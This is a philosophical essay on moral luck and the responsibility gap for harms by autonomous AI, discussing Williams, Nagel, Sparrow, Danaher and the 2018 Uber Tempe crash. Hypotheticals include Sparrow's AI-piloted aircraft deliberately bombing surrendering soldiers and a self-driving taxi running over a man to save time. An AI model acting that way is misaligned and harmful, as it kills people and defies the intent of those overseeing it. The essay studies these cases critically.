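# Moral luck and the responsibility gap for harms caused by autonomous AI systems

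## What moral luck is, and how philosophers have answered it

Moral luck is the apparent fact that people rightly blame or praise one another for things that depend partly on factors beyond their control. Two men drive home equally drunk, and one of them kills a child who steps out in front of his car. He faces a manslaughter charge and blame from people who know him, while the other man may never think about the drive again, though neither controlled where the child was. The philosopher Bernard Williams coined the phrase in 1976, Thomas Nagel replied to him in the same symposium, and most later work starts from their two papers. Writers on AI ethics have since added a related claim, that autonomous systems can create a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

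The word "responsible" has several senses, and confusing them leads to mistakes in arguments about luck. Suppose a man is watering the plants on his balcony when a pot drops onto a parked car. He is causally responsible for the dent if his elbow moved the pot. This does not imply that he deserves blame, since a gust of wind could have caused the same dent, and people routinely apply the idea to inanimate things, as Martin and Cushman (2016) observe. He is blameworthy, meaning that he deserves resentment, reproach or punishment, if he had balanced the pot on the rail knowing that it wobbled, but not if a bracket he had checked gave way through a hidden crack. In either case he is answerable, because the car's owner may properly ask how the pot came to be there and he owes an explanation of his part. He may also be liable, meaning that he has a duty to pay for the repair. The law usually settles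 that duty and does not always require fault.

The puzzle about moral luck mainly concerns blameworthiness. Few people find it strange that chance affects what a person has caused or has to pay for.

### The control principle

Khoury's *Moral Luck* traces the problem to a tension between principle and practice. Dana Nelkin gives a standard wording of the principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), which is that people are morally assessable only to the extent that what others assess them for depends on factors under their control. She adds the corollary that two people ought to receive the same moral assessment if they differ only through factors beyond their control.

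Both claims fit many of our ordinary judgments. If someone steps on your toes and you learn that a stranger pushed her, you stop wanting to blame her. If two drivers take every precaution and one of them hits and kills a dog that runs into the road, few people would think worse of that driver than of the other. But in the case of the drunk drivers, and many like it, our judgments depart from the corollary, and hardly anyone notices.

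### Williams: the painter and the lorry driver

Williams was attacking the view, which he found in its purest form in Kant, that moral worth depends on the will alone and so is open to everyone equally, however badly the world treats them. The main example in the revised version of his paper, reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, is a painter he calls Gauguin, though he doesn't stick closely to the historical facts. This Gauguin cares about his family and knows that his leaving will be grim for them, but he leaves anyway to find out whether he can become a great painter.

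Gauguin cannot know beforehand whether he has the gift, and Williams argues that only success could justify his choice. Williams looks for a moral rule that could have permitted the choice in advance and finds only absurd ones. A rule that excuses great artists can't be applied in advance, because nobody yet knows whether Gauguin is one. A rule that excuses people convinced of their own greatness would also excuse the deluded. Requiring the conviction to be reasonable would presumably mean that Gauguin should consult professors of art, which Williams also finds absurd.

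How a failure counts against Gauguin depends on its cause. If an injury on the voyage ends his painting for good, his family has suffered for nothing, but he never learns whether he was wrong. Williams calls this extrinsic luck because it comes from outside the project. It leaves Gauguin without a justification but doesn't show that he was unjustified. If he paints for years and turns out to be mediocre, the failure comes from within the project, and this intrinsic luck does show that he was unjustified.

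*Gauguin's lucky escape* (Lang 2018) points out that, for Williams, success gives Gauguin only a basis for thinking he was justified, and his family is still fully entitled to keep complaining. Even that basis is open to doubt. On the usual view, whether a decision is rational depends on what the person had reason to believe when he made it, so a man who stakes his family on a hunch has decided badly even if the hunch proves right. This objection, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, seems to me too strong to dismiss. Williams's reply relies on a second example, which has held up better than the first.

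A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that no bystander feels, not even a passenger in his cab. Williams named this feeling agent-regret, the regret a person has about what she herself did, even when she was not at fault. Friends will try to talk the driver out of it, and they are right to try, but they would think it odd if he came round too easily. Williams also offers a test for whether someone has this feeling or only accepts that somebody should cover the loss. Suppose the person learns that an insurer has already paid the victim. If that would settle his unease, he was regarding the damage externally, as a cost that had fairly fallen to him. The news might well be enough if he had broken a fence, but it would not be enough after a child's death, and the driver may look for some other way to make amends.

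The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Brian Rosebury, attributes agent-regret to the driver's rational doubt about whether he did everything he could. A real driver can almost never be sure of this, since he could have driven a little slower or noticed the child playing near the kerb. This explanation is plausible for most accidents, but it does not cover the case Williams described, in which the driver is not at fault. It also implies that a driver whom investigators had fully cleared would feel much as his passenger does, which seems unlikely.

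### Nagel: four kinds of luck

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel denied that Gauguin's case shows that luck affects morality. If success does not allow Gauguin to justify himself to others, then perhaps his deepest feelings about his choice are not moral feelings. Williams answered that a justification need not satisfy everyone. In politics, people may approve of a leader's choice and its results while those he cheated along the way still have a just complaint. Nagel did agree with Williams that luck affects morality, but he thought it did so far more widely than a few dramatic lives suggest, and he divided it into four kinds.

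Resultant luck is luck in how one's actions turn out, as when a gunman fires at his victim and a bird flies into the path of the bullet. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and moral tests one faces. Nagel's example is a man who became a concentration camp officer in Nazi Germany but would have led a quiet, harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is. People will think less of a man for envy he never chose, even if he congratulates his rivals warmly all his life. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what one does, and it merges the problem of moral luck with the problem of free will. If events before a thief's birth fixed his decision to steal, it is hard to see what part of the decision he controlled.

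If we apply the control principle consistently, we cannot judge an agent by the results of her actions, because she did not control them. We cannot judge her by her intentions either, because circumstances determined which ones she had occasion to form. We could still consider how she would have acted in other situations, but that depends on a temperament she did not choose. Earlier causes may account for whatever remains. Nagel writes that the area of genuine agency therefore seems to shrink to "an extensionless point".

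Nagel does not take this as proof that the control principle is false, because each time someone points out a new way in which a person lacked control, that fact itself seems to weaken the case for judging him. He compares the problem to scepticism about knowledge, which also arises from applying ordinary standards consistently. He believes that the problem has, in a sense, no solution.

### Where fault enters

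Nagel also discusses Williams's lorry driver, and distinguishes a faultless driver from a negligent one. A driver who is entirely without fault will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for, so Nagel writes that his example is "not yet a case of moral bad luck". But if the driver neglected to have his brakes checked, and this contributed to the child's death, he will blame himself for the death. If no child had run out, he would have blamed himself only slightly for the brakes, although the neglect would have been the same.

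On Nagel's account, resultant luck can increase a person's blame only if she was already at fault. Faultless harm, where she took all the care that could be asked of her, calls for agent-regret and perhaps repair, but not blame.

Nagel goes on to suggest a pattern. In cases of negligence and attempt, overall culpability seems to correspond to the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. Written out, with *C* for culpability, *F* for fault and *S* for seriousness:

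*C = F × S*

The formula correctly assigns no culpability to the faultless driver, whatever the harm. Read literally, though, it also assigns none whenever no harm occurs. The drunk driver who reaches home safely and the gunman whose bullet hits the bird would deserve no blame, while a motorist who neglected his brakes and killed a child would deserve a great deal. Nagel cannot have meant this, because he says himself that the lucky drunk will face some reproach. He also concedes that the formula does not fit political gambles. A product of two positive numbers is always positive, so it cannot represent how a failed revolutionary may bear blame for suffering when a successful one would have been a hero.

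A small repair keeps what is right in the remark:

*C = F × (1 + kS)*

Here *k* is the weight given to the outcome. Harmless recklessness now earns blame for the fault alone, and harm adds to that blame if *k* is above zero. Nobody has units for these quantities, but the formula isolates the disagreement. A philosopher who thinks that results never affect blameworthiness sets *k* at zero, and one who accepts resultant moral luck sets it higher. In either case, someone with no fault deserves no blame.

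### Denying moral luck

Michael Zimmerman gives the most thorough denial of moral luck. He separates the scope of responsibility, which is what a person is responsible for, from its degree, which is how blameworthy she is. On his view, a drunk driver who kills someone is responsible for more things than one who gets home safely, because he is responsible for a death, but he is no more blameworthy. *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* (2011) draws a similar distinction in law between how far an act expresses a person's fault and whether an event counts as that person's action.

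This explains why people are tempted to judge the two drivers differently without granting that they should. It is also supported by an argument from outside the usual cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to David Enoch. A basketball coach must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. Whether she chooses rationally depends on the odds she had, and a miss does not make her choice worse. If rationality does not depend on the outcome, blameworthiness might not either.

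Zimmerman extends his view beyond luck in results, which makes it harder to accept. He compares two assassins, George, who shoots his target, and Georg, who would have done the same if a truck had not blocked his line of sight. Zimmerman holds that Georg is exactly as blameworthy, because he would freely have killed had circumstances allowed it. By the same reasoning, someone who emigrated before the Nazis took power, but would have collaborated had she stayed, is as blameworthy as a collaborator. Because she never collaborated, the scope of her responsibility is zero, but its degree is just as high.

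Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, tests the view that what a person would do in other circumstances fixes how blameworthy he is. Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows that he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he takes another route. On this view, Jimmy is as blameworthy as a man who broke the promise. Limiting the view to cases where the person has no control over whether he meets the temptation does not solve the problem, because Jimmy would then become as blameworthy as a promise-breaker on the day the restaurant closed. That result is absurd and is itself a case of moral luck.

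Hanna's cases count against Zimmerman's full position, but they are compatible with a narrower one, on which luck in results never alters blame but luck in circumstances may. Hanna himself is less confident about luck in results. Anyone who defends the narrower position needs to explain why the two kinds of luck should be treated differently.

### Accepting it

Michael Moore argues that causing harm really does make a person more blameworthy. He thinks this best explains why people resent those who succeed in causing harm more than those who fail, and why they feel guiltier when they have caused harm themselves. He also thinks the control principle gets its appeal from a different idea, the ordinary sense of "luck" as something freakish. A gunman who hits what he aims at is not lucky in that sense, even though he did not control the wind.

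Robert Hartman argues that if luck in circumstances can affect blame, it is hard to deny that luck in results can too. In his example, three people set out to commit murder. Sneezy sneezes and never pulls the trigger, Off-Target fires and a bird intercepts the bullet, and Bulls-Eye kills. Hartman takes Sneezy to be less blameworthy than Off-Target, through luck in circumstances. The difference between Off-Target and Bulls-Eye is much like the difference between Sneezy and Off-Target, so Off-Target should be less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye. The first comparison is the weak point, because many people will think that a sneeze makes no difference to how bad a would-be murderer is. The would-be Nazi in Argentina is a more convincing case of circumstantial luck, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he had formed no murderous plan, which makes the analogy with a missed shot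 much weaker.

One can accept moral luck and still hold that blame requires some control. Hanna argues that the control principle does not entail its corollary. George is assessable for a murder that depended on factors under his control, Georg is assessable for his plans, which were also under his control, and the principle does not require the two verdicts to match. Michael Otsuka proposes a replacement for the principle that closely fits Nagel's remarks about the brakes. On his view, a person is blameworthy only if she had enough control to have been entirely blameless, but if she takes a risk she could have declined, the resulting harm can make her more blameworthy. A careful driver who hits a dog is blameless, while a reckless driver who hits one is more blameworthy than a reckless driver who misses. Otsuka supports this by saying that the owner of a dead dog may reasonably feel more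 resentment. A defender of the control principle can grant that the resentment is understandable but deny that it is justified, and the two sides then have no shared premise that could settle the dispute.

### The epistemic reading and the experiments

Other philosophers, including Norvin Richards, think that outcomes matter only as evidence. Observers rarely know how determined someone was to commit murder. If he succeeded, that is some sign that he meant it and planned it properly, so they blame him more. In the formula, *k* is zero, but a large *S* leads observers to raise their estimate of *F*. If they knew that two people had identical states of mind, they would judge both alike.

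This explanation works better for attempted murder than for bad brakes. Whether a child runs into the road is no evidence of what the driver was thinking when he put off repairing his brakes. If people still blame him more when he hits a child, either they count the outcome itself or they are inferring something else from it.

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), tried to find out which. They recruited Americans online and gave them a story about a mother who is running a bath for her two-year-old son. The phone rings, she tells him to stand by the tub, and she leaves the room for five minutes. In one ending he has drowned, and in the other he is standing where she left him. In the first experiment, 196 people each read one ending and rated the mother on seven-point scales. In the second, 95 people read both endings and rated both mothers. The researchers later repeated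 the comparison with 320 people and a different story, about a toymaker who does not test his paint for lead.

| Judgment | Effect of the outcome on people who read one ending (bath) | Share who rated both agents identically (bath) | Share who rated both agents identically (toymaker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 89% | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 87% | 83% |
| Impermissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 96% | 90% |
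| Punishment | 0.79 | 64% | 55% |

The first column of figures shows the difference between the two groups' average ratings in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. People who saw only one ending blamed the mother more when the child died. Most people who saw both endings blamed the two mothers equally, though many still wanted to punish them differently.

In a further experiment to find the reason, 566 people each read one ending of the bath story. Those who read that the boy drowned put the probability of an accident at 59 per cent on average, against 47 per cent among those who read that he was safe. They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have believed an accident likely, but they did not think she actually knew or foresaw more. When Kneer and Machery ran the single-ending version of the toymaker story and controlled for these estimates of risk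 and negligence, the outcome still had a significant effect on punishment but not on blame.

These findings support an altered form of the epistemic reading. People infer from the death that the danger was greater and that the mother ought to have seen it, not that she had a worse state of mind. This is a poor inference, because negligence depends on the risk at the time of acting, and both mothers ran the same risk. In a 2022 paper with Izabela Skoczeń, Kneer again discusses evidence that people think a harm was more probable once it has happened.

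Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophical puzzle does not arise, but their results do not support so strong a conclusion. Between 13 and 17 per cent of people still assigned different blame when they saw both endings, and Moore could reply that a rating scale captures what people endorse on reflection but misses the guilt and resentment on which he relies. Both stories also involve carelessness, so the results show how luck affects blame for a fault but not how people judge harm caused without fault. The results do weaken the appeal to everyday reactions, since much of the extra blame seems to come from a mistake about risk. That mistake is hard to avoid outside the laboratory because, as Kneer and Machery note, ordinary moral and legal judgment resembles the experiment with one ending. People who hear of an accident seldom have a harmless version to compare it with.

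## The argument that harms by autonomous systems leave no one to blame

The drunk driver, the mother who left the bath and the toymaker were all careless, and philosophers disagree about how much the outcome adds to their blame. The responsibility gap concerns harms in which a machine did the damage and, apparently, nobody was careless. Set out in steps, the argument for it goes like this:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had control over it and foresaw it or should have.
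2. Learning systems cause some harms that no human controlled, and that no human foresaw or should have foreseen.
3. The system itself does not deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for those harms.
5. That is bad, because somebody should.

Premise 1 combines the control condition and the epistemic condition. The words "should have" cover negligence, since a motorist who never thinks about his brakes doesn't foresee a crash but ought to. For premise 2 to be true, therefore, people must have had no good reason to expect the harms, and it isn't enough that the harms surprised them. Someone could also accept the argument through step 4 but reject step 5.

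### Matthias and the learning lift

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from ordinary machines, where responsibility depends on control. The user knows what a device will do from its operating manual or from common knowledge. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

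Matthias argues that programmers gradually lose control as they move to newer techniques. In a traditional program, the programmer writes every line and can find and correct every mistake. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules (to diagnose a faulty motor, for example), she no longer dictates the order of the steps, but she can still read the rules and fix a wrong one. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights on the connections between simple units, not as rules that can be read, so its makers can only run test cases and observe the outputs.

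Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, often continues after the system is in use. Tests before release are then a poor guide to its later behaviour, which keeps changing, and some errors are unavoidable because the system learns from them. Genetic programming produces programs through random variation and selection, so no human writes the final program. An autonomous agent, such as a robot or a web-crawling program, acts out of sight of its maker, who may learn of a fault too late to step in.

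One of Matthias's examples is a ninety-floor office tower with sixteen lifts whose software learns from the traffic. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the software should learn to leave idle lifts there, and it should stop doing so when the delegates go home. Suppose one of these lifts leaves an executive waiting on that floor for half an hour, and his company loses a lot of money because he misses a meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the firm could have predicted or prevented this wait. The firm may even have a mathematical proof that waiting times will approach the best possible, but such a proof allows for mistakes along the way. Matthias adds that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that this one won't make an error.

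This last step is too quick, because the motorist with bad brakes could not have predicted which child he would hit, or on what day, and he was still negligent about the risk. Matthias grants in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. Much of the later debate is about whether it is different.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

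In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned and the orders were clear. The system had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they do not justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the pilot is an artificial intelligence.

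The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. A system that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame, but blaming the officer becomes less fair the more a weapon chooses for itself. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and Sparrow agrees that existing autonomous weapons are close enough to artillery for the same rule to apply. A truly autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, would select its own target, and the officer's orders would influence what it did without determining it.

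Sparrow also considers whether the machine itself could be responsible. He holds that only something that can be punished can be responsible, and that only something that can suffer in a morally significant way can be punished. For a machine to meet this test, we would have to feel that we had wronged it if we punished it and then learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb. He doubts that any machine will meet the test. One that did would be a moral person, so sending it into battle in place of a human would no longer spare a person the risks of war.

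Sparrow's version of step 5 comes from the ethics of war. He thinks that respect for an enemy requires, at a minimum, that someone can be responsible for the decision to kill him, and that his relatives are entitled to know who it was and why. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, but thinks it would be unethical to use a weapon whose killings typically leave no one responsible. Schulzke answers in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already settles who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance.

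### What goes missing when no one is to blame

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility as one, including the duty to pay compensation. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates them. Courts and legislatures can solve the payment problem fairly easily, by making manufacturers liable without fault or by setting up an insurance fund, but retribution is harder. A retributivist believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their culpability, and Danaher sets a high standard for culpability, requiring intention, recklessness or gross negligence.

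He cites evidence that most people are retributivists by inclination. Every known society punishes, people will punish even when doing so leaves them worse off, and in experiments they attend more to what an offender deserves than to what would deter others. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for a culprit. Often they will find only a large team of developers who neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it, each with a small share of whatever blame remains.

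Danaher admits that a strict retributivist has nothing to regret here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. The gap he describes is between people's desire to punish someone and the lack of anyone who deserves punishment. He fears that people will pick scapegoats or lose respect for courts that cannot give them a culprit, though he also sees an opportunity for those who want criminal justice to be less retributive. His argument does not need step 5 as written, because it only requires that people will want someone to blame, whether or not they should.

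Blame is not the only thing that can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability:** no one is fairly to blame for a harm, such as a crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain to one another what they did and why.
- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation of a decision by a public body.
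- **Active responsibility:** people who design or use AI do not know that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

One of their examples is a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system that neither she nor its designers can fully explain. Suppose she works in a private clinic and the system misses a tumour. She cannot tell the patient why, which is a moral accountability gap. Suppose also that the clinic's managers knew they should first test the system on their own patients, but skipped this to save money. Their lack of motivation is an active responsibility gap, but it also makes them blameworthy, so there is no culpability gap. There is no public accountability gap either, since no public body made the decision. If the managers had tested the system thoroughly, and no reasonable test would have shown that it could miss this tumour, there would be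 no active responsibility gap, but there might be a culpability gap.

A remedy for one gap may not close another. Software that explained its diagnoses would help the doctor talk to her patient, but it would not make anyone culpable. The five-step argument concerns culpability, and the objections to it start with premise 1.

### Moral luck does not close the gap

Philosophers who accept moral luck think people can deserve blame for things beyond their control, but they still require some fault, as Nagel did with his two lorry drivers. Giving more weight to outcomes therefore increases the blame a careless developer deserves for what her system did, but it doesn't make a careful developer blameworthy, even if her system kills many people.

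Making premise 1 stricter does not help those who believe in the gap either. If blame required control over everything that contributes to an outcome, not even a drunk driver would be to blame for a death. There would be gaps everywhere, not just where autonomous systems cause harm. The argument needs a moderate control requirement that ordinary wrongdoers meet and developers sometimes do not. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that AI systems create gaps, but she doubts the value of our blaming practices in general and thinks AI does not make matters significantly worse.

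### Is it reckless to use an unpredictable machine?

Premise 2 is easier to attack. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, compares AI systems to working animals. A police dog acts on its own and does not deserve blame, and its handler cannot rule out that it will bite the wrong person. Yet we have a good idea of who is responsible when it does. Trainers must prepare the dog properly, make sure handlers can control it, and warn them of the risks. Handlers must keep it from harming bystanders. Köhler thinks designers should meet stricter standards because they have much more control over a machine than a breeder has over a dog.

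Köhler then separates two meanings of "unpredictable". In the first, nobody can say whether or how the system will do its task. This is harmless in a chess program, but sending an armed robot this unpredictable into combat is reckless. In the second, designers have tested the system and found it reliable, but they can't rule out a failure. Users of any dangerous tool face the same uncertainty, and they may still be to blame if the risk was too high or the possible harm too grave. If the risk was low and everyone took due care, Köhler calls the harm an accident and thinks it proper that no one is responsible.

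His argument also counts against Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Sparrow holds that child soldiers are too independent for their commanders to control, but too immature to be responsible for what they do. Yet few people would excuse a commander who armed ten-year-olds because he couldn't control whom they shot. Giving guns to people he couldn't control is a large part of what he did wrong. Sparrow could reply that the commander is to blame for sending the children but not for each killing. But the same is true of the motorist and his brakes, and we do not usually say that the death of the child he hit leaves a responsibility gap.

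Danaher had already considered the idea that building such machines is reckless in itself. He objects that we do not call the makers of other useful devices reckless, and that blaming designers would be unfair if they could not reasonably have expected the robot's behaviour. He is also wary of holding executives responsible in the way that military commanders are held responsible for their troops. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know of the crimes.

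These are fair objections to a blanket rule, but Köhler doesn't propose one. He thinks the answer depends on the task, the risk and the care people took. A more serious difficulty is that nobody has settled what due care requires. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this point against writers who say that bridges, too, sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Engineers have established standards for bridges, whereas lawyers are still arguing about what the designer of a learning system can be expected to foresee. Until such standards exist, it will often be hard to tell whether anyone was at fault for a harm, but it doesn't follow that no one was.

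If Köhler is right, many supposed gaps are ordinary cases of resultant luck. Two officers may deploy the same unreliable weapon, with only one deployment ending in a massacre. Both officers were reckless, and the moral luck debate is about whether the deaths make one of them more blameworthy. A true culpability gap remains only where no one was at fault for the harm.

### Blaming the machine

Premise 3 has critics too. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, describe Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He sees a man lying in a dark, narrow lane. Stopping would delay him and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, makes the same calculation and does the same thing. Travis's act shows that he is ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber's act also expresses a lack of good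 will, which they analyse as having no basic desire for what is right or good.

Altehenger and colleagues call this blameworthiness in the attributability sense. It means that we can fittingly think badly of the agent and disapprove of what it did, but not that the agent deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. It is doubtful that Tesber, the taxi, qualifies. Lacking a desire for the good cannot be enough, because a falling rock lacks one too, so the view depends on the taxi having real desires of some other kind. Even if it has them, Altehenger and colleagues concede that their argument cannot close a gap that concerns whom to punish or who must explain. The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems to organisations, which many people do hold responsible. But Danaher notes that after the financial crisis of 2008, the public was not content with fines for banks and wanted individual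 bankers punished.

Ordinary people are more willing to blame machines than most philosophers are. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) turned Sparrow's case into an experiment. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or were not native speakers. Each participant read that a general had sent an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot had bombed surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants were told that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They then rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was and, in separate questions, how causally and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

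| Moral responsibility | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 87 | 117 |
| How much lower the machine pilot scored than the human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| How much higher the general scored when he sent the machine | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Machine pilot's average against the midpoint of the scale | Above | No significant difference | Above |

The second and third rows give differences in standard deviations. People thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether a human or a machine flew the aircraft. When the pilot was a machine, they moved some responsibility to the general, though they still rated him less responsible than a human pilot. The average responsibility rating for the pilot and general together was about the same in both versions.

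Sparrow wrote that people "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine, which looks wrong as a claim about people in general. The results also fit Danaher's prediction that people will want someone to blame, but they do not show that EMEX2 deserved blame. Kneer and Christen regard blame for such systems as misplaced, and suggest that people may be imagining intentions or recklessness that the system does not have. The story's statement that EMEX2 makes its own decisions encourages this. Each participant also saw only one version, and comparing Woods and EMEX2 directly might change their answers, as it did in the bath experiments.

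People's willingness to blame machines does not usefully fill the gap either. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* links such blame to perceiving a mind in the machine, and cites earlier evidence that people blame AI more when doing so serves their interests. A manufacturer could exploit both tendencies by giving its product a face and a name. Danaher warned of this in 2016. The tactic would be worst where the manufacturer really was at fault.

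### Is a gap a bad thing?

Some philosophers deny that there is a problem to solve. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) is the bluntest. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, he holds that there is no gap once we are clear about the concepts. Peter Königs doubts that gaps would be a problem even if they exist. According to Gogoshin, he replies to Danaher that legal sanctions justified by their future effects could satisfy the public's desire for justice. Huzeyfe Demirtas argues that the gap is inevitable, unproblematic and not new.

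Matthias's own paper helps support the claim that the gap is not new. Before discussing learning machines, he describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Signals take twenty minutes to arrive, there is a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. No learning was involved, and he doesn't find the result troubling. If a learning vehicle falls into the same hole after equally careful preparation, it is hard to see why the lack of a culprit should be worse. Learning systems may make such cases more common, but any activity with some remaining risk will produce them.

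Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some gaps. Moral choices can be tragic, in that no option satisfies all the competing considerations. One way people cope is by handing the choice to someone else, and Danaher thinks one advantage of autonomous machines is that they let us accept certain responsibility gaps around such choices. A hospital that let software decide which of two patients got its last ventilator might spare a doctor a terrible burden. But whoever chose the software and approved its criteria for ranking patients could still be at fault for doing so badly.

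Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that responsibility gaps are harmful because people who can avoid blame have less reason to be careful, victims may go without compensation, and anger with no proper target can turn into helplessness. The first worry is serious, but it mainly concerns people who have behaved badly and have an excuse, and better standards of care would leave them with fewer excuses. Liability without fault could provide compensation for victims. As for their anger, if everyone took due care, then nobody should be blamed, however much the victims may want it.

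Sparrow's demand is harder to dismiss. The relatives of a dead soldier want to know who decided to use the weapon that killed him, and why. An officer can owe them that explanation without deserving blame, so they are asking for answerability. Step 5 is much more plausible if it means that someone should have to answer for the death than if it means that someone should be blamed.

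## Operators, teams and human control

Many autonomous systems have a person close by whose job is to watch the machine and step in if it fails. When someone gets hurt, that person is an obvious candidate for blame. The best-documented case is a 2018 death in Tempe, Arizona, where several people besides the operator had made mistakes.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 40 miles an hour. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

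The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash, and relied on the driver instead. Vasquez had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time.

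Cabin video shows that Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, but what she was looking at is disputed. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout, and the NTSB concluded that the phone distracted her. Her lawyers said that phone was on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a company phone, as Billeaud and Snow report in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*.

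The investigators also found many failings at Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had no dedicated safety manager, and supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin videos. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on and its sensors working perfectly. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed their radar frequencies and left the Volvo system on.

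The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The agency does not assign blame, so that task fell to prosecutors. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). The company had settled with Herzberg's family less than two weeks after her death, according to Riess and Sottile's *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

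### Luck on the road and luck in the job

Earlier in the same trip, Vasquez had passed along the same stretch of road and looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident. At the 45-mile-an-hour limit, a car covers about a third of a mile in that time. The glance before the crash lasted about five seconds. The difference in outcome was resultant luck, and other operators had better luck. The NTSB reports that Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Others probably broke the policy too, because the company usually checked the videos only after someone had reported a problem.

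Zimmerman would hold any equally inattentive operator just as blameworthy as Vasquez, while someone who accepts resultant moral luck would blame her more. The view that outcomes matter only as evidence of fault is less useful here than usual, because the camera had recorded where she was looking. But investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had watched her videos before the crash, and people looked for her inattention only because of the death.

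The criminal charges also depended on luck, since negligent homicide requires a death. Vasquez instead pleaded guilty to endangerment, which under Arizona law means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The conviction therefore depended less on the outcome of Vasquez's conduct, but luck still played a part because the offence requires that somebody was in danger.

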